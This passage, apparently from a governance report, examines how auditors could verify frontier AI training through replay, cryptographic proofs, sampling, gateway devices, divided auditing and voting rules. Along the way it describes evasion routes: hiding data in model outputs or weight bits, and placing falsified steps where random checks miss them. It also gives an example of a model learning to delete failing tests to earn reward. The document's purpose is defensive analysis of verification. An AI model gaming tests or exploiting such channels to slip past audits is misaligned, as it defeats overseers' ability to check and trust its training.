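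### Replay in an enclave, or a proof instead

Jin and colleagues' system, AFTune, is for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network over a few training steps. The company records what enters and leaves each block and sends the customer hashes of these records. Later the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave on the company's premises replays them. Because each block is small, the enclave never has to hold the whole model and can run on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU.

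Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, took 11% to 28% longer with this recording. Replaying one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. Even with the largest blocks, the record took up 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a run with a billion examples would need about 87 petabytes. Storing the record is manageable for a short fine-tuning job but a serious expense for a frontier run. The scheme also has the weaknesses of enclaves on a suspect's premises.

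Zero-knowledge proofs don't require a trusted chip or an honest committee. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and final weights and proves that each training step was correct. An auditor can then ask about the data or the model, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. Checking whether a set of 1,020 flower photographs contained copyrighted images cost $108. Anyone can verify a proof of a training step in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single image took 26 to 328 seconds, even for a small image classifier.

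Proofs have continued to require a lot of time and memory as the models have grown. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though this kind of fine-tuning trains only a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, for which AI chips are poorly suited, and must account for every intermediate value in the computation. Proving one step for a 7-billion-weight model required 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on a GPU only because the prover works through one layer at a time.

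| Source | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What stays private | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion weights, full training | Up to 19% more time, 11% more memory | Training program; data, for some checks | Scrambled software on the trainer's machine |
| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning | 11–28% more time, plus heavy storage | Weights | An enclave |
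| *OVIG* | 4 billion weights, up to about 1 billion of them trained | 14.3% more computation | Nothing that the committee replays | A majority of the committee |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Small image classifier | 26–328 seconds per image | Weights and data, but not architecture | Cryptography |
| VeriLoRA, as reported by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion weights, small add-on trained | About 1,000 times the step | Data and weights | Cryptography |

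Even the proofs do not protect everything a frontier developer wants to hide. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a proof of training normally reveals the training procedure, because the verifier needs to know which computation it covers. But proofs can enforce rules on hidden data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a valid proof shows that training used only permitted examples and kept to set quotas, without revealing the examples or gradients.

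Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training is possible. Liu and Sharma class their work as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware. Proving only a sample of steps would take less time, but at VeriLoRA's ratio, proving 3,200 steps out of a million would still take more than three times as long as the whole training run on the same hardware. Replaying those steps would take 0.32% of the run's time.

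### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the steps in the record are false. One randomly chosen check misses them with probability $1-p$. If the auditor makes $k$ independent checks, all of them miss with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of catching at least one false step is

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an auditor who makes 3,200 checks when 0.1% of records are false. The chance that every check misses a false record is $0.999^{3200}$, or about 4%, so the auditor catches the developer about 96% of the time. The same 3,200 checks would give the same odds for a million records or a billion, as long as 0.1% are false.

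The auditor needs roughly $3/p$ checks for a 95% chance of detection. The table applies this to a run of a million steps on 100,000 chips. The last column shows how many chips the auditor would need to finish the replays in the time the run took.

| False steps | Replays for a 95% chance | Auditor's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 3 |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 | 300 |
| 20 | About 150,000 | 15,000 |

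The last case needs about 139,000 replays if the auditor never picks the same step twice. An auditor who samples steps therefore needs few replays to catch a developer that understates its compute by a tenth or trains for weeks on undeclared text, but must repeat a large fraction of the original computation to catch a few targeted changes. Challenging 1% of the steps, as Liu and Sharma do, would almost certainly catch at least one of 1,000 false steps, but would have only an 18% chance of catching any if there were 20.

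A serious attack may need only a few training steps. Liu and Sharma cite research which found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples, regardless of the model's size. As runs grow, the poisoned share shrinks and random checks become less likely to find it. Jin and colleagues consider an attack with 1,401 poisoned examples. In their small batches, these would spread over at least 22 blocks of four steps, and checking a tenth of the relevant blocks would catch the attack 90% of the time. A frontier run can have thousands of examples in one batch, so all 1,401 might fit in a single step.

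Saving checkpoints less often takes less storage but makes concentrated cheating harder to catch. If the developer saves its state only every 1,000 steps, a million-step run has 1,000 stretches to choose from. A developer that falsifies 1,000 steps in a row can fit them all into one stretch, and an auditor who replays 1% of the stretches has a 1% chance of picking it. Checking 1% of the individual steps would take the same amount of replay and catch this developer more than 99.99% of the time.

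Auditors can catch a particular kind of cheating more often by checking where it must leave a trace. Poisoned data, for example, has to enter through the first layers of the network. For a poisoning rate of 10%, Jin and colleagues calculated that checking a random 20% of all blocks would catch the attack 36% of the time, while checking 10% of the input blocks would catch it 98% of the time. An auditor can also compare the hash of every batch with the declared dataset without replaying any training. Neither check helps if the developer declared the poisoned examples as part of its dataset, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their proofs.

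False alarms limit how small a fraction of falsified steps an auditor can detect. If honest replays fail 0.1% of the time because of rounding, 3,200 checks will produce about three failures on average. A developer that falsified 0.1% of its steps would produce about three more, and the auditor would have trouble telling the two cases apart. In *OVIG*'s tests, up to 0.433% of honest steps failed before the safety margin was added. Widening the margin reduces false alarms but lets more falsification go undetected, so exact replay is valuable even if it requires the auditor to use the same type of hardware as the developer.

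*OVIG* takes a deposit from the company that does the training, relying on the threat of punishment to make up for a low chance of detection. Cheating is unprofitable when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain, leaving aside false alarms and the cost of the work. With an 18% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about 4.5 times the gain. That might deter a contractor who wants to save on electricity, but it is less likely to deter a frontier developer that expects to win a market or a government that expects a military advantage.

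### What the record leaves out

The auditor can replay only recorded steps, so replay reveals nothing about undeclared computation. A developer could honestly record all of a training run on 90,000 chips and use another 10,000 for a model it never mentions, and the recorded run would still pass every check. In terms of the four subgoals, replay supports the claim that the declared work happened as declared.

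An auditor could start by comparing the recorded work with the data centre's capacity, but chips break down, wait for data and run below full speed. If the recorded work accounts for 40% of theoretical capacity one month and 37% the next, repairs or a secret experiment could have caused the drop.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols that would let a developer show that a data centre's work is divided into separate compartments, and so is not frontier training, without revealing what the work is. Serving a finished model can be divided in this way, whereas frontier training necessarily requires the chips to work together. The protocols would be useful for the many data centres that a developer declares as serving customers, but they cannot rule out a second training run in a data centre where one is already allowed.

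### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters and leaves the building instead of watching every chip, because a secret model is of limited use if its results can never get out. Their design for a gateway device, published in June 2026, is meant for rival states and does not rely on any chip that both sides trust. They cite a survey that concluded that no single technique can assure a buyer that a capable adversary has not tampered with a chip during design or manufacture.

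The device sits on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. Its main component is a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two. It has no electronics to reprogram, and each side can attach its own equipment to one of the beams. The traffic passes through the following stages:

1. *Agreeing on random numbers.* Internet messages carry technical fields, such as port numbers, that a sender can choose freely and could use to smuggle out data. The device overwrites them with random numbers, which neither side may control. Each side first commits to a number, and then both reveal theirs and combine them. If the developer chose 1011 and the verifier 0110, they write 1 wherever the digits differ and get 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the result is random.
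2. *Cleaning the traffic.* The device overwrites the free fields and sends the messages on at fixed times, because a sender could also signal through the gaps between them. Both sides watch through splitters to see that it uses the agreed numbers.
3. *Hashing.* A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of the messages. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
4. *Checking the hashes.* A splitter on the outgoing line gives the developer a copy. The developer computes the same hashes itself and can confirm that nothing else is leaving. It also controls the timing of this line, so that the verifier's processor cannot signal through delays.

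The verifier has a list of hashes and the times at which it received them. Later it picks some at random, and the developer has to produce the original messages, which must match the hashes, along with the model and settings that generated the messages. Machines in a sealed facility then repeat the computation, and the verifier learns the outcome without seeing the messages or the model.

Cankaya and colleagues leave the details of this facility to other work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* places it in rooms with no outside network connection. Large machines do the replay, and each side uses its own small processors to hash, compare and control what leaves the room, so neither side needs to trust the large machines. Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback if the computation they require falls far enough.

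No one has yet built the gateway, though its designers think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. They assume that guards and inspections prevent any other connection to the outside, such as a hidden radio or signals sent through the power line. They estimate that faked hardware failures could still leak about 1,000 bits a day through the device, which is too little to steal or smuggle a model but enough to report whether a secret experiment worked.

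The model's answers are a much wider channel. If replay has to tolerate small differences, a developer can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, the developer could smuggle out 40 million bits per second. At that speed, sending out the weights of a 100-billion-weight model would take about 11 hours. Exact replay would close most of this channel, which is another reason to want it.

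### What training would require

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for inference traffic, the questions and answers that pass between a finished model and its users. Each answer leaves the building soon after the model computes it, and the sealed facility can recompute it separately. During training, the chips exchange gradients inside the building, so the gateway might record little between a dataset going in and a model coming out months later.

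To account for that model, the developer would need a chained record of the training steps. The hash of the outgoing model would have to match the record's last entry, and the hashes of the incoming data would have to match the batches in the record. The gateway would thus let auditors check both ends of the record against evidence that the developer did not write. They would still have to sample the steps in between, because the developer could bring data in under a false description or generate it inside the building with an undeclared model.

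Cankaya and colleagues suggest placing further taps on the internal network to capture the numbers that the chips exchange, and plan to describe these taps in later work. The internal network carries far more traffic than the connections at the edge of the building. These taps would make it harder to run a second training job in secret, because its chips would also need to exchange gradients.

The sealed facility would also have to be larger. Repeating one answer takes only a copy of the model, but repeating a training step also takes the optimizer's state, the whole batch and enough memory for the intermediate results. The 300 chips in the earlier table would be enough for 3,000 replays if the state before each of those steps had been saved. If the auditor had to start from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, each replay would take about 500 steps on average, and checking the sample would take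 more computation than the original run. To avoid this, the developer could save more states, or the auditor could announce which steps it will check soon after they run, before the developer deletes their states.

Exact repetition matters even more for a model than for an answer. If the auditors tolerate differences in the last binary digit of each weight, a developer can hide a message in those digits. In a model with 100 billion weights, the message could be 12.5 gigabytes, enough to hold a smaller secret model.

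Where records and replay cannot cover the work, restrictions on the hardware might make secret training impractical. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping the memory of inference machines every few minutes, which would erase a new checkpoint before the developer could finish copying it elsewhere. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work around such limits, unless AI speeds up the research. Wiping could help enforce a ban on training in certain data centres, but it would not suit a permitted training run, which has to keep its checkpoints.

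All of this applies only to data centres that the auditors know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the same approach, leaves undisclosed ones out of scope and treats them as mainly a political problem.

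## Dividing the checks among several auditors

A committed record and a way to replay it don't determine which auditor checks which part. Showing each auditor less material limits what any one of them can leak, but if no one else checks the same material, a captured auditor can approve a false record unopposed. Five ways of dividing the work balance these risks differently. In the table, the row for random stretches assumes five auditors, with two checking each stretch.

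| Division | One auditor sees | Two who pool see | What can slip through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By subject | One kind of record | Two kinds | Whatever a captured specialist passes; faults that span subjects | Lowest, since nobody repeats a check |
| By random stretch | 40% of stretches, and the whole model | 70% of stretches | False work where both auditors are corrupt | Every replay happens twice |
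| By data centre | One site's data, and the whole model | Two sites' data | False work at a captured auditor's site; breaches that only show in a total | Auditors and machines at every site |
| By secret shares | Random-looking numbers and the verdict | The same, or the whole model if two is enough to rebuild it | Whatever the agreed program does not test | Thousands of times the ordinary computation |
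| By role | The program, a key or encrypted files | Possibly everything | Weaknesses that the program's reviewer missed or ignored | One run, plus coordination |

### By subject

The best argument for dividing the checks by subject is that they need different skills. One auditor searches the training data, another compares the declared compute with the logs, a third runs safety evaluations and a fourth reads the reward code. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the result and can subcontract to specialist teams.

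The weakness is that only one auditor checks each subject. If the developer has a 5% chance of capturing any given auditor, its chance of capturing at least one of four is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. Its odds may be better than that, because it knows which subject it wants to lie about and can concentrate on that auditor. Brundage and colleagues' standard for high assurance relies on at least one of several auditors being honest and competent. That assumption is too weak when the checks are divided by subject, because an honest compute auditor doesn't help if the developer lies about the data.

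### By random stretches

Replaying a stretch of training requires no expertise in data or rewards, so any auditor with the right machines can do it. Suppose a random draw assigns each stretch to two of five auditors, A to E. A belongs to four of the ten possible pairs, so it sees 40% of the stretches. If A and B pool what they know, they miss only the stretches assigned to two of C, D and E, which account for three of the ten pairs, so together they see 70%. If both are corrupt, they can pass false work unopposed only on the 10% of stretches assigned to both of them.

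In general, with $n$ auditors, $r$ of them on each stretch and a coalition of $c$, the coalition sees a share

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{r}\Big/\binom{n}{r}$$

of the stretches and covers a share

$$\binom{c}{r}\Big/\binom{n}{r}$$

alone, where $\binom{n}{r}$ is the number of ways to choose $r$ auditors from $n$. For five auditors, this gives:

| Auditors per stretch | One sees | Two who pool see | Two corrupt auditors alone cover | Three corrupt auditors alone cover |
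|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The timing of the draw matters more than the choice between two and three. If the developer knows in advance which stretches of the record will go to its two allies, it can put all its false entries there without risk of detection. Holding the draw after the developer has committed to the record prevents this, because the allies can then hide only the false entries that happen to be assigned to them. In the earlier example of 3,200 checks on a record with 0.1% false entries, two corrupt auditors would neutralise about 320 checks, and the chance of detection would fall only from 96% to 94%.

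Checking each stretch twice is also less likely to catch cheating than using the same number of replays to check more stretches once. Checking 3,200 stretches twice takes 6,400 replays, enough to check 6,400 stretches once each. The corrupt pair would control 40% of those checks, but the three honest auditors would still check 3,840 stretches, which raises the chance of detection to 98%. These figures assume that one honest auditor's failed replay is enough to start an inquiry, which depends on the group's voting rules. Assigning two auditors to a stretch is useful mainly for protecting an honest developer from an auditor who falsely reports a failure.

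The division is also less private than the percentages make it look. To replay even one stretch, an auditor needs the full checkpoint from just before it, with all the weights and the optimizer's state. Even an auditor with a single stretch therefore has a complete copy of the model, and one with 40% of the stretches has many. The training data is hardly safer, because a 40% sample of the batches gives almost the same estimate as the full set of how much is code or medical text.

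Random division therefore hides the model only if the replay runs in a protected place, such as an enclave or a sealed room, and the auditor receives only the outcome. The random draw then determines only which auditor's result the group relies on for each stretch of training.

### By data centre

Some frontier runs already span several data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples and expect the practice to spread because a single site often cannot get enough electricity. Usually, each site holds a copy of the model and computes gradients on its part of the data, and the sites combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections between them.

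DiLoCo, a method from Google, lets the sites work alone for much longer. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces it back to federated averaging, with "islands" of computing power in place of phones. As there, every site starts a round from the same weights, $w_t$, and trains on its own data, here for $H$ steps. The $R$ sites then average their changes:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\left(w_{t+1}^k - w_t\right)$$

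Federated averaging with equal amounts of data at each site would add $\Delta_t$ to $w_t$. DiLoCo instead passes $\Delta_t$ to a second, outer optimizer, which produces the next shared weights. Suppose two sites start with a weight of 1.00 and move it to 0.90 and 0.80. Federated averaging would set it to 0.85. DiLoCo's outer optimizer treats the average change of −0.15 as a direction, and moves the weight further that way if earlier rounds also moved it that way. According to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026), the original DiLoCo tests used models of 60 million to 400 million weights on at most eight GPUs, and cut the data sent between machines by an order of magnitude.

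This structure could suit a site-by-site audit, because each site works alone for $H$ steps and an auditor can replay its round without data from the other sites. Another auditor can check the averaging, which takes very little computation compared with training. If an undeclared site had contributed, the declared changes would not produce the recorded average. A million-step run that synchronised every 500 steps would have only 2,000 exchanges between sites to record.

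The record would still be large. In DiLoCo, each site keeps its own optimizer state between rounds, whereas standard federated methods reset it. To replay a site's round, the auditor therefore needs that site's previous optimizer state as well as the shared weights, and the developer has to commit to a separate chain of states for each site.

Each auditor sees only the data from one site, but every site has a complete copy of the model, so dividing the checks by site also requires a protected place for replay. This division is easier to corrupt than a random one, because a developer that captures one of five site auditors can do all its prohibited training at that site. To prevent this, the group could pick each round's auditor at random after the site has committed to its results, but each auditor would then see data from every site.

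It is unclear how many frontier runs would suit this kind of audit. Kryś and colleagues report that low-communication methods often cut synchronisation by as much as a factor of 500, and that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, was synchronised only every 38 minutes. But developers have a reason to synchronise more often, because the copies drift further apart the more steps they take between synchronisations, and the combined model gets worse. If the sites exchange gradients after every step, the auditor at one site also needs a record of everything that arrived from the others.

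### By secret shares of the model

Secret sharing would let auditors test a model that none of them can see. The developer gives each auditor's server a share of every weight. The servers can add shared numbers as they do in secure aggregation, but multiplying two of them takes some preparation. Suppose two servers hold shares of a weight, 7, and an input, 3, with arithmetic modulo 100 as before:

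1. Beforehand, a dealer picks two random numbers, say $a = 12$ and $b = 45$, works out their product, $540 \equiv 40$, and gives each server shares of all three.
2. The servers jointly reveal the weight minus $a$, which is $7 - 12 \equiv 95$, and the input minus $b$, which is $3 - 45 \equiv 58$. These results disclose nothing about the weight or the input, because $a$ and $b$ are random.
3. Each server uses the revealed numbers and its own shares to compute a share of the product:

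$$wx = ab + (w-a)\,b + (x-b)\,a + (w-a)(x-b)$$

Here the four terms are 40, 75, 96 and 10. They add up to $221 \equiv 21$, which is $7 \times 3$.

A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token and uses functions such as softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) that require the servers to exchange many rounds of messages. If the two servers collude, they can also reconstruct the entire model.

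*FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) applies the idea to federated learning. Pairs of clients train a model, and each client holds only a share of it. A trusted server draws new pairs every round and relays the messages, so no client knows its partner. That may prevent collusion among thousands of clients, but five auditors can form only ten pairs and could soon guess their partners. The scheme would also bring back a party that everyone has to trust, in this case the server.

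A cheaper option is to give each party some of the model's layers. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) measured how much training it takes to restore a model's performance when some of its weights are missing. The amount depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and location. They concluded that splitting might work in some settings where training is very expensive. Frontier training is very expensive, but their experiments used image recognition and video games. An auditor working with a rival developer would also have plenty of chips for rebuilding the missing layers.

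#### An auditing protocol

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, present a protocol called Arc for auditing a model without revealing it or its training data:

1. *Training.* The data's owners commit to their datasets, and the machines that train the model commit to the result. Signatures bind these commitments into a receipt.
2. *Use.* When the model answers a query, the receipt grows to cover the question and the answer. It takes up only 720 bytes, however large the model is.
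3. *Audit.* Someone who doubts the answer gives the receipt to a group of auditing machines. The owners of the data and the model enter them again as secret shares. The machines check them against the receipt, run one of a list of permitted tests, and reveal only the result.

One test looks for the training examples that most influenced the answer. If an owner enters different data or stops the audit partway, the protocol identifies that owner. This helps oversight because a developer that could sabotage audits anonymously would have little reason to fear them.

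Comparing secret shares with a commitment is the difficult part, because hashing a large dataset on shares takes very long. Arc instead treats the data $x_1, \dots, x_d$ as the coefficients of a polynomial:

$$g(\beta) = x_1\beta + x_2\beta^2 + \dots + x_d\beta^d$$

The machines draw a random $\beta$ and compute $g(\beta)$ from the shares, which takes only additions and multiplications by public numbers. The owner then proves that the committed data gives the same value. For the data (3, 1, 4) and $\beta = 2$, the value is $6 + 4 + 32 = 42$. An owner who changed the 4 to a 5 would get 50. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than $d$ points, and the protocol draws $\beta$ from a range so large that $\beta$ will practically never be one of them. A random mask keeps the value from revealing anything about the data.

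These checks added 11 minutes to one pass of training BERT, a language model with 85 million weights, on 2,500 examples. A version based on hashing would have added 1.1 days. But the training itself took 5.4 days, using secret shares split among three machines that followed the protocol.

A frontier developer would train on its own machines without secret sharing. Arc allows this but then requires a cryptographic proof that the training was correct, and such proofs are far too slow for large models. Lycklama and colleagues considered replay as a substitute but found it unattractive, because the auditing machines would have to repeat the training on secret shares. The receipts and the comparison of inputs could still be useful in frontier audits.

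#### What it costs now

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports some of the fastest results for running a finished model between two servers, and *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does the same for fine-tuning. None of these papers reports how long the same work takes without protection, so the last column is a rough estimate from the usual operation counts. It assumes $10^{14}$ operations per second, a tenth of the full speed of an H100 chip.

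| Work | Time on secret shares | Ordinary time, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: 64 tokens through LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Xie and colleagues: one training step for a small add-on to RoBERTa-large, 32 short texts | 60 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| Lycklama and colleagues: one pass over 2,500 examples, BERT | 5.4 days | 2 seconds |

The slowdown is therefore about 1,000-fold for running a model and 20,000-fold for the training step. The BERT figure is even worse, partly because Lycklama and colleagues used ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

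An audit would probably be slower than these tests. Ma and colleagues treat the model's weights as public by default and hide only the user's input. Their method also needs 160 gigabytes of single-use keys for those 64 tokens, so a thousand short test questions would need 160 terabytes. Xie and colleagues' complete fine-tuning run took 2.5 hours and used 3.9 terabytes of traffic per party over a fast local connection, but took 27.7 hours over a slower long-distance one. The longer time is more relevant because independent auditors should keep their servers in separate buildings. In earlier work that Xie and colleagues cite, adjusting all of RoBERTa-large's roughly 355 million weights took 65.9 hours.

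Adding auditors would increase traffic. Lycklama and colleagues say that secure computation scales extremely poorly with the number of parties. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) does report tests with 11 to 63 parties, but they ran on 11 servers, so some parties shared a machine in the larger tests.

Replaying frontier training this way is not feasible for now. In a 58-day run of a million steps, each step takes about five seconds. If secret sharing made it 10,000 times slower, one step would take 14 hours on clusters of the same size, and 3,000 replays would take almost five years. The results would not match the developer's record either, because secure computation uses a different number format. Xie and colleagues' gradients differed from exact ones by about 0.5%, and their system discarded between a tenth and half of the steps because of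 arithmetic failures. A tolerance wide enough for such errors would give a dishonest developer a lot of room to cheat.

Revealing some intermediate values saves time, but Xie and colleagues show that it can also let a participant copy what is being trained. In earlier protocols, a data owner helps to train a company's add-on to a public model and sees some intermediate results. From a single step on 32 texts, the data owner could build a copy that agreed with the company's add-on on 99.2% of test inputs. Seeing only the model's final scores gave about 94% agreement, which is less impressive because on three of the four tasks, a model that the data owner trained alone already agreed up to 92.2% of the time. Copying a small add-on is much easier than copying a frontier model, but an auditor who fine-tunes a developer's model as part of a test could also be suspected of copying it.

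### By role

The auditors can also divide the powers needed to run a check. Auditor A reads the checking program and approves it. Auditor B holds the key to the developer's encrypted files and releases it only to a program that A has approved. Auditor C runs the program in an enclave. Only C receives the files, and it cannot read them. This is a form of the joint control that Bluemke and colleagues proposed, which they compare to a safe-deposit box that needs several keys. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls it "shared model governance".

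Some pairs of auditors could defeat this arrangement. B and C can decrypt the files together. A and C can agree on a program that prints out the weights, and B will release the key because A has approved it. If A is corrupt, it can produce a false pass on its own by approving a test so easy that no model would fail it. B can also block any audit by withholding the key.

Giving each vulnerable role to more than one person adds little work, because the check still runs only once. Two reviewers could be required to approve the program, and three people could hold shares of the key, any two of which would release it. Separate roles also work well with random replay. The reviewers approve one replay program, a random draw picks the stretches of training to replay, and the key holders make sure that nothing else runs on the checkpoints.

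### What anyone has tried

Nobody appears to have published or tried a check in which several auditors divide up a frontier training run. *OVIG* comes closest. It uses a replay committee, and the provider is paid only if every sampled stretch of training passes. But the owner publishes the initial model, dataset and training procedure at the start, so the committee spreads responsibility for the verdict and doesn't have to keep anything from its members. Liu and Sharma's method hides the training program but has no group of auditors.

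### Faults that no partial view reveals

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair software and rewards it when all of a project's tests pass. In 3% of the training tasks, the model can edit the test files, and it learns to delete tests that fail. The auditor of the reward code finds that it counts passing tests correctly. The data auditor finds ordinary software projects. The evaluation auditor keeps the test files out of the model's reach, so the model can't delete tests during the evaluation. Replay also misses the fault, because it reproduces the same flawed training. To find the fault, someone has to look at the reward code, the affected tasks and the model's attempts together.

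Lycklama and colleagues' survey of auditing methods suggests that different checks require different access. Checking the quality of a dataset requires only the data, and scoring a model on a fixed set of questions requires only the model. Verifying the training algorithm requires both. An auditor needs the data, the model and the answer to trace a bad answer to the examples or data provider responsible.

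An auditor can see these things together without seeing all of them. In the software example, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen tasks, each with its reward code and the model's attempt, has a 95% chance of seeing at least one where the model could edit the tests. A small sample of every kind of record is therefore better for finding recurring faults than complete access to one kind. The developer has to show the auditor its reward code and 100 tasks, but can keep the weights and the rest of the data secret. The auditor still has to recognise the problem, and a fault that affects one task in 100,000 would almost certainly not appear in the sample.

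Other breaches are visible only in the total across sites. If five sites each use $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations on one model, five site auditors can all truthfully report that their site stayed below a limit of $10^{26}$, even though the run used twice that much. Kryś and colleagues call splitting a run this way "compute structuring" and warn that low-communication training makes it easier. Small errors in replay raise a similar problem, since each auditor would see only part of the errors' running total.

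Secure aggregation suits these cases better than it suited the audit of a single developer's secrets, because several independent auditors each hold a figure they have already checked, and the group needs only the sum. The auditors must still know which figures belong to the same training run. If a developer spreads its run over several cloud companies under different names, Kryś and colleagues expect this to be hard to detect unless those companies share information about their customers.

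## Combining the verdicts and guarding against collusion

Once the auditors have finished their checks, they need a rule for combining their findings into one decision. The rule determines how often violations are missed, how often honest developers are accused, and how many auditors a dishonest developer has to win over.

### Any one, a majority or all

Suppose five auditors independently check the same claim. Each catches a violation 70% of the time and wrongly reports one in a clean run 5% of the time. If any one auditor can raise an alarm, a violation escapes only when all five miss it, which has a probability of $0.3^5$, or 0.2%. But the group also flags $1 - 0.95^5$, or 22.6%, of clean runs, because a single mistaken report is enough to raise an alarm.

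If the rule requires at least $m$ of $n$ auditors to report a violation, the chance of an alarm is

$$\sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $p$ is 0.7 for a run with a violation and 0.05 for a clean one. The table also covers three ways in which the auditors might not be honest or independent. A captured auditor never reports a violation, and a false accuser, perhaps one who secretly works for a rival, always does.

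| Reports needed | Violations missed | Clean runs flagged | Missed, with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot | Missed, with two captured auditors | Clean runs flagged, with one false accuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.2% | 22.6% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 100% |
| Two | 3.1% | 2.3% | 12.8% | 21.6% | 18.5% |
| Majority (three) | 16.3% | 0.1% | 24.7% | 65.7% | 1.4% |
| All five | 83.2% | Under 0.001% | 84.9% | 100% | Under 0.001% |

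A unanimity rule for raising alarms would work very badly, because most violations would go unreported even if every auditor were honest, and the developer could block any alarm by corrupting one auditor. A majority rule among five auditors works tolerably if at most one is corrupt. If two are corrupt, the other three must all catch a violation to raise an alarm.

The blind spot weakens the any-one rule most. It might arise because all five auditors use the same test, which the developer has learned to pass, or rely on the same chip maker's attestation. The miss rate then rises from 0.2% to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0024$, or about 10%. Two fully independent auditors would do better, both missing a violation only 9% of the time.

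These figures apply only when the auditors have examined the same thing. If they divided the work by subject, four auditors who never saw the training data should not be able to outvote the one who did. A majority vote discards outliers, as the median does in federated learning, but in an audit the outlier may be the only auditor who examined the part where the problem is.

### Reporting a violation and halting a run

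The any-one rule catches the most violations, but most of its alarms may be false. If one run in 20 breaks the rules, the five auditors would raise a genuine alarm in 5% of all runs and a false one in 21%, so fewer than one alarm in five would be genuine. An alarm would therefore justify investigating a run, but not switching off 100,000 chips.

It therefore makes sense to let any auditor report a violation but to require several parties to approve a halt. Baker and colleagues recommend such approval for any enforcement action. They have in mind chips that block work that breaks the rules, or that slow down without regular licensing. Such chips would make violations harder, but whoever controlled the licences could use them against a rival that had done nothing wrong.

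Baker and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which the verifier can see what work the developer licenses but can't block it. A few of the developer's own chips, known to the verifier, issue the licences, and the verifier monitors all communication with them. Somebody could still sabotage these chips, so they suggest keeping backups in highly secure locations.

Between an alarm and a halt, they set out several intermediate steps for ambiguous findings:

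1. The verifier asks for clarification. In arms control, permanent commissions of experts have handled such questions.
2. It investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by raising the rate of random checks there.
3. It uses more intrusive methods. Tests might return more information, or more people might read the developer's records, starting with the developer's own staff.
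4. In extreme cases, it demands that some or all of the developer's clusters be switched off during the investigation.

The parties can also impose part of a penalty when evidence is ambiguous, so that a developer cannot build up a serious violation from many doubtful ones. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a developer's refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

If a closer investigation confirms 95% of real violations and clears 99% of false alarms, combining it with the any-one rule would miss 5.2% of violations and lead to action against 0.2% of clean runs. A simple majority vote has a similar rate of false accusations but misses three times as many violations. However, the combined approach would require investigating about a quarter of all runs.

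### Settling a disputed replay

Some disagreements can be settled without a vote. If an auditor replays part of the training run and gets a different result from the developer's, a referee can identify which result is wrong without repeating the whole calculation.

Suppose the developer and an auditor have both computed a million steps from the same starting weights and ended with different models. The referee asks each for the hash of its record at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the two diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The referee then repeats the check at the midpoint of that half, and keeps halving until a single step remains. This takes about 20 comparisons, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million. The search finds the first disagreement because each hash in the chained record depends on all the earlier entries.

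*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea, known as refereed delegation, to neural network training. It compares many hashes per round, so with 100 at a time, three rounds would narrow a million steps to one. Each party saves 100 checkpoints during training and reruns only the disputed stretch to produce more closely spaced ones, which repeats about 1% of the original training.

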